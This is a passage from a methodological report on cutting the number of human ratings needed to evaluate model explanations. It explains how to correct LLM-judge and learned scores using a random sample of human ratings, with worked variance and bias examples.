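Chaganty and colleagues tested their estimator on 10,000 human judgments and found that it reduced the number of ratings needed by only 7% to 13%. They also proved that no other unbiased method could guarantee better results from the same information. When people edited summaries to improve them instead of grading them, the ratio of noise to real differences between summaries fell to about a third of its previous level. People could edit free-text explanations in the same way, although the number of edits would measure something slightly different from a grade.

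The best way to divide a fixed number of ratings also depends on the aim. Scoring individual explanations requires several raters per explanation, while estimating an explainer's average works best with one rating for each of many explanations. If half of the variance is noise, 100 ratings spread over 100 explanations give an average with a variance of 0.010, while five ratings for each of 20 explanations give 0.030. The ratings should still come from many people, so that a few strict raters do not shift the average.

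### The need for a random sample

The correction works only if the rated explanations are a random sample of those the average is meant to cover. Suppose a learned score overrates large heatmaps by 1 point and is accurate on the others. If half of an explainer's maps are large, the score is 0.5 points too high on average. But if only 10% of the maps that people rated are large, the measured error is 0.1, and the simple correction leaves the estimate 0.4 points too high. The margin of error would not reflect this bias.

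Several common practices break this assumption. One is to rate only the explanations that look interesting. Another is to discard explanations on which raters disagree, as Stradiotti and colleagues did in the football study. A third is to train an automated score on the same ratings used to correct it, which makes its errors look smaller than they are on new explanations. Researchers can avoid this last problem by training the score on some of the ratings and measuring its error on the rest.

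*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tries to correct for non-random samples, such as those from which some raters have dropped out. Its method gave reliable margins of error when the LLM's ratings were good enough and the human-rated cases differed only moderately from the target population. The LLM's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o Mini. With a random sample of 100 human-rated cases and 1,000 unrated ones, adding LLM ratings with those correlations would give about the same precision as 120 human ratings for GPT-5 and 105 for GPT-4o Mini.

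### Correcting LLM judges

LLM judges are obvious candidates for correction because they are cheap and can be badly biased. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested the method on machine translation, where people had already rated every output, so the true averages were known. The 95% confidence intervals from an LLM-based metric alone contained the true difference between two translation systems only about 30% of the time. After correction, they contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than the intervals from human ratings alone.

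The learned score example shows how misleading an uncorrected interval can be. With 1,000 scores, the average of 3.9 has a margin of error of only 0.06, so the interval runs from 3.84 to 3.96, well above the corrected estimate of 3.45.

Gao and colleagues also found that comparing two systems on the same inputs is usually better. Using different inputs for each system raised the variance of the corrected comparison by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. For explainers, this means asking people to rate both explainers' explanations of the same predictions. How much the metric reduces the need for human ratings then depends on how well it tracks the *difference* between the two ratings, which may be harder to predict than the ratings themselves. With few rated examples, the standard statistical test could also produce too many false positives, so Gao and colleagues offer a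 permutation test as a safer alternative.

Nobody seems to have applied this correction to ratings of explanations yet, but some teams already collect most of the data it requires. One professor interviewed for ExCritique usually has people rate a small subset of a dataset and compares those ratings with automated scores for the whole set. *Rule2Text* (2025), which evaluates plain-language explanations of logical rules in databases, checked an LLM judge against human ratings of 100 explanations. Those ratings came from earlier rounds of prompt development, so correcting the judge's average for the final explanations would require human ratings of a new random sample of them.

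The same correction would work for measures of performance. Researchers could test how well people predict a model's outputs on 100 cases with an explainer's help, run simulated participants like ConSim's on those cases and 1,000 more, and use the human results to correct the simulated ones. If people and LLMs succeeded on quite different cases, the simulation would add almost nothing, but a properly chosen λ would keep it from making the estimate much worse.
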